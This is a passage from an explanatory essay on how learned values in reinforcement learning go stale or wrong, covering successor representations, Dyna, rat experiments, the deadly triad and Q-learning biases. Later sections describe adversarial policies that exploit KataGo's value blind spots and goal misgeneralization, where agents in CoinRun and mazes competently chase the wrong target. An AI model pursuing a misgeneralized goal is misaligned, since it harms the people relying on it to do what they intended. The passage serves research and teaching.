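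Suppose the win raises the cached value of left by 0.5. Planned values favour right by an extra 0.2, so the weighted average shifts towards left by $0.61 \times 0.5 - 0.39 \times 0.2 \approx 0.23$. After a win on the usual screen, both would favour left, and the shift would be about 0.38. A person with the median weights therefore still tends to repeat the choice, but less strongly. Individuals differed a lot, though, and the influence of planning was clear in only 10 of the 17.

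The team also scanned the participants' brains. Prediction errors in the ventral striatum, an area that receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflected both cached and model-based values, although the team had expected them to reflect cached values alone. The signal was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. This is a problem for the view that one part of the brain caches values, another plans, and the two compete for control.

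There are good reasons to treat the 61 and 39 per cent figures with caution. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points to earlier work showing that planning barely increases reward in the original task, so people may not have bothered to plan. Feher da Silva and Hare raised a more serious objection in 2020. When they explained the task through a story that made sense of its rules, people's choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken model can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. For example, a person who wrongly believes the symbols have swapped screens will repeat a choice that won after an unusual transition, which looks like habit but comes from planning. The weights in the two-step task could therefore reflect people's understanding of the instructions as much as their reliance on cached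 values.

### Storing where one is going

In 1993, Dayan proposed a compromise between caching and planning, the successor representation. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted, and keeps the rewards separately. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it, the entry for state $s'$ when starting from $s$ is

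$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(S_t = s') \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

where the indicator is 1 when the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The trained corridor gives these numbers:

| Starting in | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If $r(s')$ is the reward for leaving room $s'$, the value of a room is the sum of its row with each entry multiplied by the matching reward:

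$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,r(s')$$

With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the value of A is 0.81, as before. When the agent finds a penalty in C, it changes $r(C)$ to −1. The next time it computes the sum, it gets −0.81 for A without having to simulate the walk.

The agent can learn the table with TD. It treats each visit as if it were a reward and bootstraps from the row of the next state:

$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbb{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\,]$$

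Here $\mathbb{1}_s$ is a row with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. TD's old weakness remains, but it now affects its predictions of where the agent will go. Suppose leaving C still brings a reward of 1, but someone installs a trapdoor in B that drops the agent outside for nothing. If the agent starts in B and falls through twice, the entry for C in row B goes from 0.9 to 0.45 and then to 0.225. Row A still has 0.81 in that column, so an agent in A sets out for a reward it can no longer reach. A planner that knew about the trapdoor would value the walk at 0.

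The table also depends on the policy. If the agent has never entered a cupboard next to B, its expected number of visits there is 0, so learning that the cupboard contains a large reward does not change the value of A.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the basic design. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Suppose the reward was 10 for the first sequence and 1 for the second. Participants then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In one condition the rewards had been swapped, and in the other the final pictures had been swapped, each keeping its reward. Either way, the first sequence now led to 1 and the second to 10, so people should have switched their preference between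 the two starting pictures, even though they hadn't seen those pictures again.

A pure planner would switch when either the rewards or the sequences had changed, and a learner with cached values would switch in neither case. Someone using a successor representation would switch only when the rewards had changed. In two studies, people adapted somewhat to changed sequences but better to changed rewards. Momennejad and colleagues take this as evidence that people use a successor representation along with some planning.

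I would expect the same asymmetry from a planner that simply learned rewards faster than routes.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes such a planner in its simulations, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After seeing one changed transition, a planner with these rates would still put most of its weight on the old route.

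### Practising in imagination

An agent with both a world-model and cached values can use the model to correct the values. Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, does this with the ordinary TD update. After each real step, the agent picks some states and actions it has tried before, uses its model to predict what would follow, and updates its values as if the predicted steps had just happened.

In the corridor with the penalty, the agent comes back from C with $V(C) = -1$ and knows the order of the rooms. It can imagine the step from B to C and then the step from A to B, updating the values as it goes. With a step size of 0.5, one backward sweep lowers $V(A)$ from 0.81 to 0.405. A second lowers it to 0 and a third to −0.30, so the agent takes the side door without incurring the penalty again. If it has to choose before it has done the sweeps, it walks down the corridor.

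The simplest kind of replay uses stored records of real steps instead of a model. These records still include the many times the agent left C and received 1, and replaying them would push the value of C back up. Replay brings the values in line with the new knowledge only if the agent discards the old records or outweighs them with newer ones.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a small maze in which an agent with no imagined updates needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With 5 imagined updates per real step it needed about five episodes, and with 50 it needed three. But imagined practice depends on an accurate model. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps, and the standard Dyna agent never finds it because its model still has a wall there, so its imagined updates keep favoring the longer route. The textbook's remedy is a bonus for actions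 the agent hasn't tried for a long time.

Something similar may happen in brains. Cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire at particular places also fire in sequence while the rat is resting. Foster and Wilson reported in 2006 that these sequences often run backwards just after the rat has finished a run, which is the efficient order for spreading value from a reward. But replay could also be strengthening memories or helping the rat plan, so the backward order alone doesn't show that the rat is updating its values.

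The evidence from human choices is more direct. In 2014, Gershman, Markman and Otto changed the rewards in the later part of a task and then tested people's choices at the start of it. People adapted, but less if they had been doing a second task while learning about the change. The researchers concluded that a planning system trains the cached values by replaying experience. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked people to rate an irrelevant feature that had been displayed when they chose. The ratings rose and fell with reward, but the effect depended on whether the action was the one they should have taken. So what people knew about the task seems to have affected a value that had no use in planning.

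Replay makes the contrast between agents that cache values and agents that plan less sharp than the corridor example suggested. If an agent replays enough between learning a fact and having to act on it, its cached values will look like the results of planning. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, a test would have to make the agent act before it has had time for that replay.

### The salt experiment

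The full rats had to taste the pellets before they stopped working for them. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) found that rats didn't always need to taste anything. Each time one metal lever came out of the wall, with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The 12 rats learned to turn away from this lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which came before sugar water, and ignored a third, which predicted nothing.

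After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state that laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day the lever came out again, this time with no salt water. The first time it appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats found the lever partly repulsive again.

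Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a cached value can't explain this. Everything the rats had experienced with the lever was bad, so its cached value would have stayed negative until they tasted the salt in their new state. They call the rats' evaluation model-based because the rats must have remembered what the lever predicted, not just how bad it was. But they note that a planner normally takes the worth of an outcome from memory. The rats had no memory of this taste being nice, so something else had to supply the new value.

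Robinson and Berridge describe the change with the model of Zhang and colleagues, in which the body's current state adjusts a cue's learned value. For a cue followed directly by its outcome, the formula comes down to

$$\tilde V = r + \log\kappa$$

where $r$ is what the animal learned and $\kappa$ stands for the current state of the brain and body. At $\kappa = 1$ the learned value is unchanged. If the lever's learned value is −1, it becomes attractive once $\kappa$ goes above about 2.7. But a single $\kappa$ for all cues would have made the third lever attractive as well, and it didn't. So $\kappa$ has to apply to salt in particular, and the brain must still have some record that this lever means salt. The formula describes the flip without explaining how the brain knows which cue to flip.

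Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns many separate predictions of bodily events, such as an imminent taste of salt, and sends them to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The lever produces the same prediction whether or not the rat needs salt. What changes is the response of the innate circuits, which treat coming salt as bad in a well-fed rat and good in a deficient one. Evolution supplied the missing value. (Dopamine neurons respond to the taste itself in a similar way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that their activity fell below baseline when rats tasted salt normally, but rose after sodium depletion, by more than it had for sugar.)

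Byrnes objects to calling this model-based because the term would then cover both an innate rule and planning with a learned world-model, which he considers very different. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both accounts require a learned link from the lever to salt and a fresh judgement of what salt is worth.

His account also claims that predictions of bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction, much faster than the general prediction of value. He uses this to explain an experiment that seems to contradict the salt result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. These rats had to press the lever, walk over to the drink and open a flap to reach it, whereas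 in the salt experiment the salt arrived at the moment the lever withdrew.

A related study of hunger provides decent support for this. Rats immediately changed how often they opened the flap, but they didn't change how much they pressed the lever until they had tasted the food in their new state. Byrnes admits that distance isn't the only possible explanation, since salt and sugar water might also differ. He also raises the possibility that ordinary rats are sometimes slightly short of salt, and have learned from mildly salty food that salt is good at those times. If so, the salt-deficient rats were generalising from experience, and a cached value that took the body's state as an input could have produced the result.

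A third explanation keeps cached values but stores several of them. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up according to current needs, an idea that *Reward Bases* develops in detail:

$$V(s) = w_1V_1(s) + w_2V_2(s) + \cdots + w_nV_n(s)$$

Suppose the lever has a stored value of 1 for salt and 0 for everything else. With a weight of −1 on salt, the rat avoids the lever. When a salt shortage changes the weight to 1, the lever becomes attractive at once, without any planning. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* argues that the mechanism must be this simple, because insects, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. The mechanism works much like the successor representation, in that the agent stores what it expects to happen and evaluates it when it has to choose.

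So the salt experiment is strong evidence against one fixed cached value per cue, but it doesn't show that the rats planned. An experiment that changes what a cue leads to could help to test whether they did. Suppose rats learned that the lever leads to a tone and the tone leads to salt, and then learned, without the lever, that the tone now leads to nothing. If they later became short of salt, rats using a stored prediction of salt would still be drawn to the lever, while rats that planned would ignore it.

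### World-models trained only to predict value

In all these cases the agent knows something about the world that its values don't yet reflect. In some programs, by contrast, the values determine what the agent knows, because the designers train the world-model to get values right.

Grimm, Barreto, Singh and Silver worked out the theory in a 2020 paper on what they call value equivalence. Take a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same result as the environment whenever one uses it to do a Bellman update with any of those policies and functions. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the condition is

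$$\tilde r_\pi + \gamma\tilde P_\pi v = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi v$$

where $r_\pi$ gives the expected rewards, $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and the tildes mark the model's versions.

Suppose an action leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1. The action is then worth 0.5. A model in which the action always leads to a third room, W, worth 0.5, gives the same value. The model is completely wrong about where the agent goes, but this does no harm while those values hold. If the agent then finds that Y is worth 3, the action is worth 1.5, but the model still gives 0.5 because it doesn't include Y.

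Requiring the model to work for more policies and more value functions rules out more of these false models. In this example, a second value function with Y at 3 would rule out the model that always leads to W. Grimm and colleagues proved that enough policies and functions rule out every model except the true environment. The reason to require less is that a small model can't represent everything. In their experiments, small models trained for value equivalence led to better plans than small models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible.

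But a model like this could fail Tolman's test. In a maze without food, every reward is 0 and so is every value. A model in which each turn leads back to the start predicts these values perfectly, so the agent could train without learning the layout. It would then have to learn the layout from scratch when food appeared on day 11.

MuZero learns the model it plans with. It trains the model to predict rewards, values and the policy along sequences of moves it has played. The model isn't trained to reconstruct the board or the screen, so its internal states can leave out anything that doesn't help with those predictions.

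*What model does MuZero learn?* tested how well MuZero's learned model could evaluate policies unlike those that had produced its training data. The model's value predictions got worse as the policies differed more, which limits how much MuZero can improve by planning. In practice, the policy network hides some of this weakness by steering the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

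MuZero plans before every move, but it is less flexible than the rat that stores the layout of the maze and the contents of the boxes. If someone changed a game's scoring after training so that a previously harmless object on the screen reduced the score, MuZero's internal states might not represent the object, and it would first have to learn to represent it.

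## When are learned values simply wrong?

The corridor agent's cached values were once correct but had become out of date. Values can also be wrong when nothing has changed, because the learning method estimated them badly. This section is about how well values predict the return, not whether the rewards are right. The convergence guarantees for tables of values don't extend to neural networks, so a network's errors may never go away.

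### A target that moves away

When values are stored in a table, correcting one state's value doesn't change the others. A neural network computes every value from the same parameters, so correcting one state's value also changes the values of other states. These can include the next state, whose value was used to compute the target.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates the danger with a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). The agent moves from the first state to the second, and every reward is 0. It estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, so both estimates would be correct if $w = 0$.

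Suppose $w$ starts at 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and the agent updates only the first state. The target is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, the TD error is 0.8, and $w$ rises to 1.08. But the second state's value has risen too, so the next target is 1.944 and the error has grown to 0.864. Every update has the same effect:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value, although there is no reward. It would grow without limit at any discount factor above 0.5.

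Sutton and Barto call the combination responsible the deadly triad: function approximation (computing values from shared parameters), bootstrapping and off-policy data. The data are off-policy here because the agent doesn't update the two states in the same proportions as its policy visits them.

Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example. With a table, the first state's value would settle at 0.9 times the second state's. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and $w$ would shrink by a tenth at each update.

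To see the effect of on-policy data, suppose the second state leads back to itself, as in a similar example in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). The second state's target is then $1.8w$ and its current value is $2w$, so each update there multiplies $w$ by 0.96. An agent that follows its own policy enters the second state once and then updates it repeatedly, so $w$ shrinks toward 0. Updating both states equally often would instead make $w$ grow, because each pair of updates would multiply it by $1.08 \times 0.96$, or about 1.04.

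Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* traces divergence to the lack of a fixed objective. Each TD update changes the targets as well as the estimates, whereas a method that fits recorded returns has a fixed error to reduce. TD(0) still converges to a good approximation when the data is on-policy and the values are weighted sums of features. With neural networks, training can diverge even when the data is on-policy, as in an example cited in *Learning to Play* (2026).

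### Impossible values in Atari games

Many successful programs nevertheless combine all three parts of the triad. For example, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games using a neural network to estimate action values. It trained on stored steps from its own past policies, so its data was off-policy.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 games, using 336 combinations of settings for each. They kept rewards between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so true values could not exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in magnitude. With the ordinary Q-learning target, 61 per cent of runs produced estimates above that bound in magnitude. The estimates often passed a million, but they never grew without limit and typically came back below 100.

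The two-state example can recover in the same way. If the agent also learns a second parameter, $u$, and estimates the values as $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, the estimates first rise sharply and then settle at 0.

One-step Q-learning produced impossible values in 94 per cent of runs. Ten-step returns, which bootstrap less, cut this to 21 per cent. Replaying surprising steps more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52 to 77 per cent. The rate also rose with network size, from 53 per cent for small networks to 67 per cent for larger ones, although the larger ones played better. The team had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can behave more like tables.

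Runs with impossible values tended to play badly. A few with values around 1,000 played reasonably well, which suggests that their values were inflated but still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

One effective remedy was to compute the targets with a copy of the network, called a target network, and to refresh that copy only occasionally. If the agent in the two-state example refreshed its copy every 100 updates, $w$ would grow 1.8-fold over those updates instead of 2,200-fold, so it would still diverge, but more slowly. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) studies target networks in theory, but only for values that are weighted sums of features.

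### The highest of ten guesses

Q-learning can also overestimate values because it takes the maximum over the next state's action values. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. Q-learning uses the highest one in its target, so on average it overestimates the next state's value by that amount.

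*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that errors from any source can make the highest value estimate too high, whether they come from chance, too little data or a network that can't fit the true values. This must happen when all the actions are equally good and the errors add up to zero without all being zero.

Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target one step before the ten actions is too high by $0.9 \times 1.54 \approx 1.39$. If that state also has ten equally good actions with fresh errors, the target one step earlier is too high by $0.9 \times (1.39 + 1.54) \approx 2.63$. Over a long chain of such states, the excess approaches 14.

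The excess can change the agent's choices only when it differs between options, which it usually does. Suppose an agent can enter a room with two doors or a room with ten, and its estimates for the doors have the same kind of error as before. If every door in the first room is worth 0.5 and every door in the second is worth 0, the agent should enter the first. But the highest of two errors averages 0.56 and the highest of ten averages 1.54, so on average the agent values the first room at 1.06 and the second at 1.54. It will often prefer the second room just because more doors give it more chances to overestimate.

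Designers sometimes inflate the values of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver distinguish this from Q-learning's overestimation bias, which appears only after an update and does not necessarily favour the actions the agent knows least about.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One picks the next action and the other says what it is worth:

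$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_b Q_1(s',b)\big)$$

If the two sets have independent errors, $Q_2$ is no more likely to overestimate the action that $Q_1$ overestimates most than to overestimate any other. With ten worthless actions, the average target is then 0, the correct value.

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that double Q-learning tends to underestimate values slightly. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and $Q_1$ picks the worse one a fifth of the time. An unbiased $Q_2$ will then value the choice at 0.8 on average, although the better action is worth 1.

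Double DQN applies the idea to DQN by using the main network to choose the action and the target network to estimate its value. The target network is an older copy of the main one, so their errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) therefore describes the method as only partly reducing the bias.

In tests by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games, and in two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, switching to Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7. The effect varied between games, with the score rising from 70 to 180 in Asterix but falling from 63 to 21 in Centipede.

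### Values that assume an impossible policy

A third kind of error, delusional bias, can occur even without noise or divergence. It arises when a learned value is based on a combination of future choices that the agent's network can't represent. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) describe it in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

In their example, an agent passes through four states in a row and can go on or stop in each. Going on from the fourth state brings a reward of 2. Stopping in the first brings 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but one time in ten it carries the agent to the fourth state. All other rewards are 0, and there is no discount. The agent computes all eight action values from two parameters, $x$ and $y$:

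| State | Value of going on | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x | y |
| 2 | 0.8x | 0 |
| 3 | −x | 0 |
| 4 | −x | y |

Going on in every state would earn 2. But the agent goes on in state 2 only if $x$ is positive and in state 3 only if $x$ is negative, so it can't go on in both. The best policy it can represent stops in state 1 and goes on if it lands in state 4, which earns $0.3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$ on average.

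Q-learning doesn't find that policy. When $x$ is negative, going on from state 3 looks good, so the target for going on from state 2 is high. Fitting that target pushes $x$ up, which lowers the value of going on from states 3 and 4. If the agent explores half the time, the updates settle at about $x = -0.235$ and $y = 0.279$. In state 4, going on has a learned value of 0.235 and stopping has 0.279, so the agent stops one step short of a reward of 2. Its policy earns only 0.3.

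If the agent skipped the updates that rely on incompatible choices, Q-learning would find the best representable policy. Double Q-learning wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it corrects a different error, which comes from choosing actions whose estimates happen to be too high. A larger network could solve this example, but Lu and colleagues point out that any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't represent.

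Their solution stores several values for each action, along with the future choices each value depends on. It discards a value when no representable policy could make all those choices. They prove that this method finds the best representable policy, but it requires a table and so doesn't scale to large problems.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that needs less computation, which penalises a network when its values conflict with the action choices behind its earlier targets. It improved DQN in 16 of 19 Atari games when the penalty was tuned for each game, and in 11 with one fixed setting.

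Su and colleagues also built a fuller version that trains several candidate networks and keeps the most promising. Compared with ordinary DQN given the same number of candidates, it scored at least 10 per cent higher in 16 of 59 games and more than 1 per cent lower in 8. They infer from such gains that delusional bias occurs in practice. This evidence is indirect, because a penalty can also help simply by making training steadier.

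### Acting on a wrong value

An agent that compares values seeks out actions it overvalues, and trying them can correct the error. Suppose an agent correctly values a safe action at 1 but values a risky one, which is really worth 0, at 3. If the step size is 0.5 and only the next reward counts, taking the risky action twice lowers its estimated value to 1.5 and then 0.75, so the agent switches to the safe action.

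Undervaluing is harder to correct, because only exploration makes an agent try an action that it wrongly rates as worse.

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't correct either mistake by trying the action. If every recording shows the safe action, nothing in the data contradicts the value of 3 that the network happens to give the risky one. The error also spreads to states that the recordings cover well. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning gives the state before this choice a target of 2.7, although the best available return from there is 0.9. Longer training only makes the network fit the 2.7 more closely.

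*Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) cites earlier research that found that an agent could visit a state often and still keep a wrong value for it, because it never visited the state that the target depended on. More data helps only if it includes the missing states or actions.

In an actor-critic agent, the critic's mistakes also shape the actor. A common remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. If one critic values the risky action at 3 and the other at 0.5, the target uses 0.5. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* credits the method with great success in reducing the build-up of errors. But using the lower estimate creates a bias towards undervaluing actions, which exploration has to correct.

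### Recent progress

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made value learning more reliable in particular settings, but has not produced a general guarantee for Q-learning with deep networks. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) examines a method that measures values relative to a baseline. Subtracting the same baseline from every value doesn't change the agent's choices. The paper reports stable learning and much less noise than standard TD, with limits on the noise that hold even for discount factors close to 1. It leaves the extension to Q-learning, where the maximum causes problems, to future work.

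For agents that learn from recordings, the clearest gains come from methods for long horizons, such as SHARSA and *Transitive RL*, though SHARSA did not master all four of its test tasks.

### KataGo's blind spot

Stable training doesn't ensure accurate values in every state. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, trains its value network to predict the winner of games it plays against itself. Like AlphaZero, it learns from final results, so bootstrapping can't explain its mistakes.

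Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo's stones were captured. A Go expert on the research team learned how to exploit this weakness by studying the game records, and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

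Training an opponent this way amounts to searching for positions where KataGo's values are most wrong, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning selects the most inflated estimate. High accuracy in ordinary games therefore gives little protection against such an opponent. Looking further ahead helps, but KataGo's search scores the positions it reaches with the same value network.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The new networks soon beat the original attacker almost every time. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again.

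In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks and tried their own defences. The table combines results from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI. All the attacks in the table use rings. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
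|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Newer still | 65,536 | 56% |

At 10 million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Some of these rates come from only 40 or 50 games, and each attacker had a different amount of training, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. But each defended network was still vulnerable to a new version of the attack. Without using a ring, another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

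Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. The defence did make attacks at higher visit counts require more computing power.

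Human players find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the networks seem to learn each variant separately. To test whether the type of network caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter positions that expose its mistakes.

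*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) points to a similar cause in another Go network. In one problem, the network judged some positions the wrong way round, in one case with a confidence of 0.99. The problem involves a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones in order to capture stones in return, and the paper suggests that the training games contained too few examples of it.

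## When do learned values aim at the wrong thing?

KataGo's values failed in positions that its training games rarely reached. Values can also predict reward accurately throughout training but depend on something that merely accompanied the reward. In new situations, the agent then still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralization.

### Running past the coin

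*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and everything else earns 0. The researchers trained actor-critic agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

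They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward function was correct throughout, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But in every training level, getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. Suppose a critic adds up a weight for the wall and a weight for the coin. Weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 all predict the reward perfectly. If the wall gets its weight first, it blocks learning about the coin, just as the tone blocked learning about the light in the earlier example.

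An agent that ran into monsters or got stuck when the coin moved would have failed in a different way, by losing its skills. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes. To tell the two failures apart, they test whether a path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of a fixed set of reactions. On scripted paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-pursuer, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

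### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

The team compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor that sought the highest estimate would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

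Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning that each learns some patterns more easily than others. The three-room corridor suggests how that could happen. The critic has to tell the rooms apart because their correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but the actor can ignore which room it is in because the correct action is always to go forward. In CoinRun, the critic uses the wall as a sign that the reward is close, while the actor can do well with little more than "move right and avoid obstacles". No training episode continued beyond the wall, so training never corrected the mismatch between actor and critic.

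Anyone who had read this agent's goal off its critic would have predicted that it would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Because the actor doesn't consult the critic when it chooses, even a critic with perfectly correct values could accompany an actor that pursues something else. A Q-learning agent's values would be better evidence of its goal. (The passable wall was new to both parts of the agent, so the 114 cases don't show how often actors and critics disagree in general.)

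### Keys, corners and colours

In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest brings a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key soon led to a reward. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons that showed its inventory in the corner of the screen.

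With five chests and ten keys, a sixth key brings no further reward. The agent had learned to seek keys when they reliably led to reward, and it kept seeking them when they no longer did. The critic's estimates may have changed in the new levels, but the actor's behaviour did not adapt.

The team also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and they still went to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would have counted as correct generalization.

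### What the networks represent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a network from the same project pursues more than one goal, depending on the situation, rather than simply going to the corner. The network had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the team ran it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy. Being close to the cheese in a straight line affected the choice even after the team allowed for path length.

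The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers had picked, though they couldn't send it everywhere. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

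The agent in CoinRun seems to have learned much less about the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand control to a more expert agent when it was uncertain which action to take. It mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better.

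They then trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The program that received the screen image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the original agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the representation doesn't contain the coin. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, correcting this agent's values would first require teaching it to represent coins. The maze network, by contrast, already represents the cheese and sometimes goes to it.

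### Which feature acquires the value

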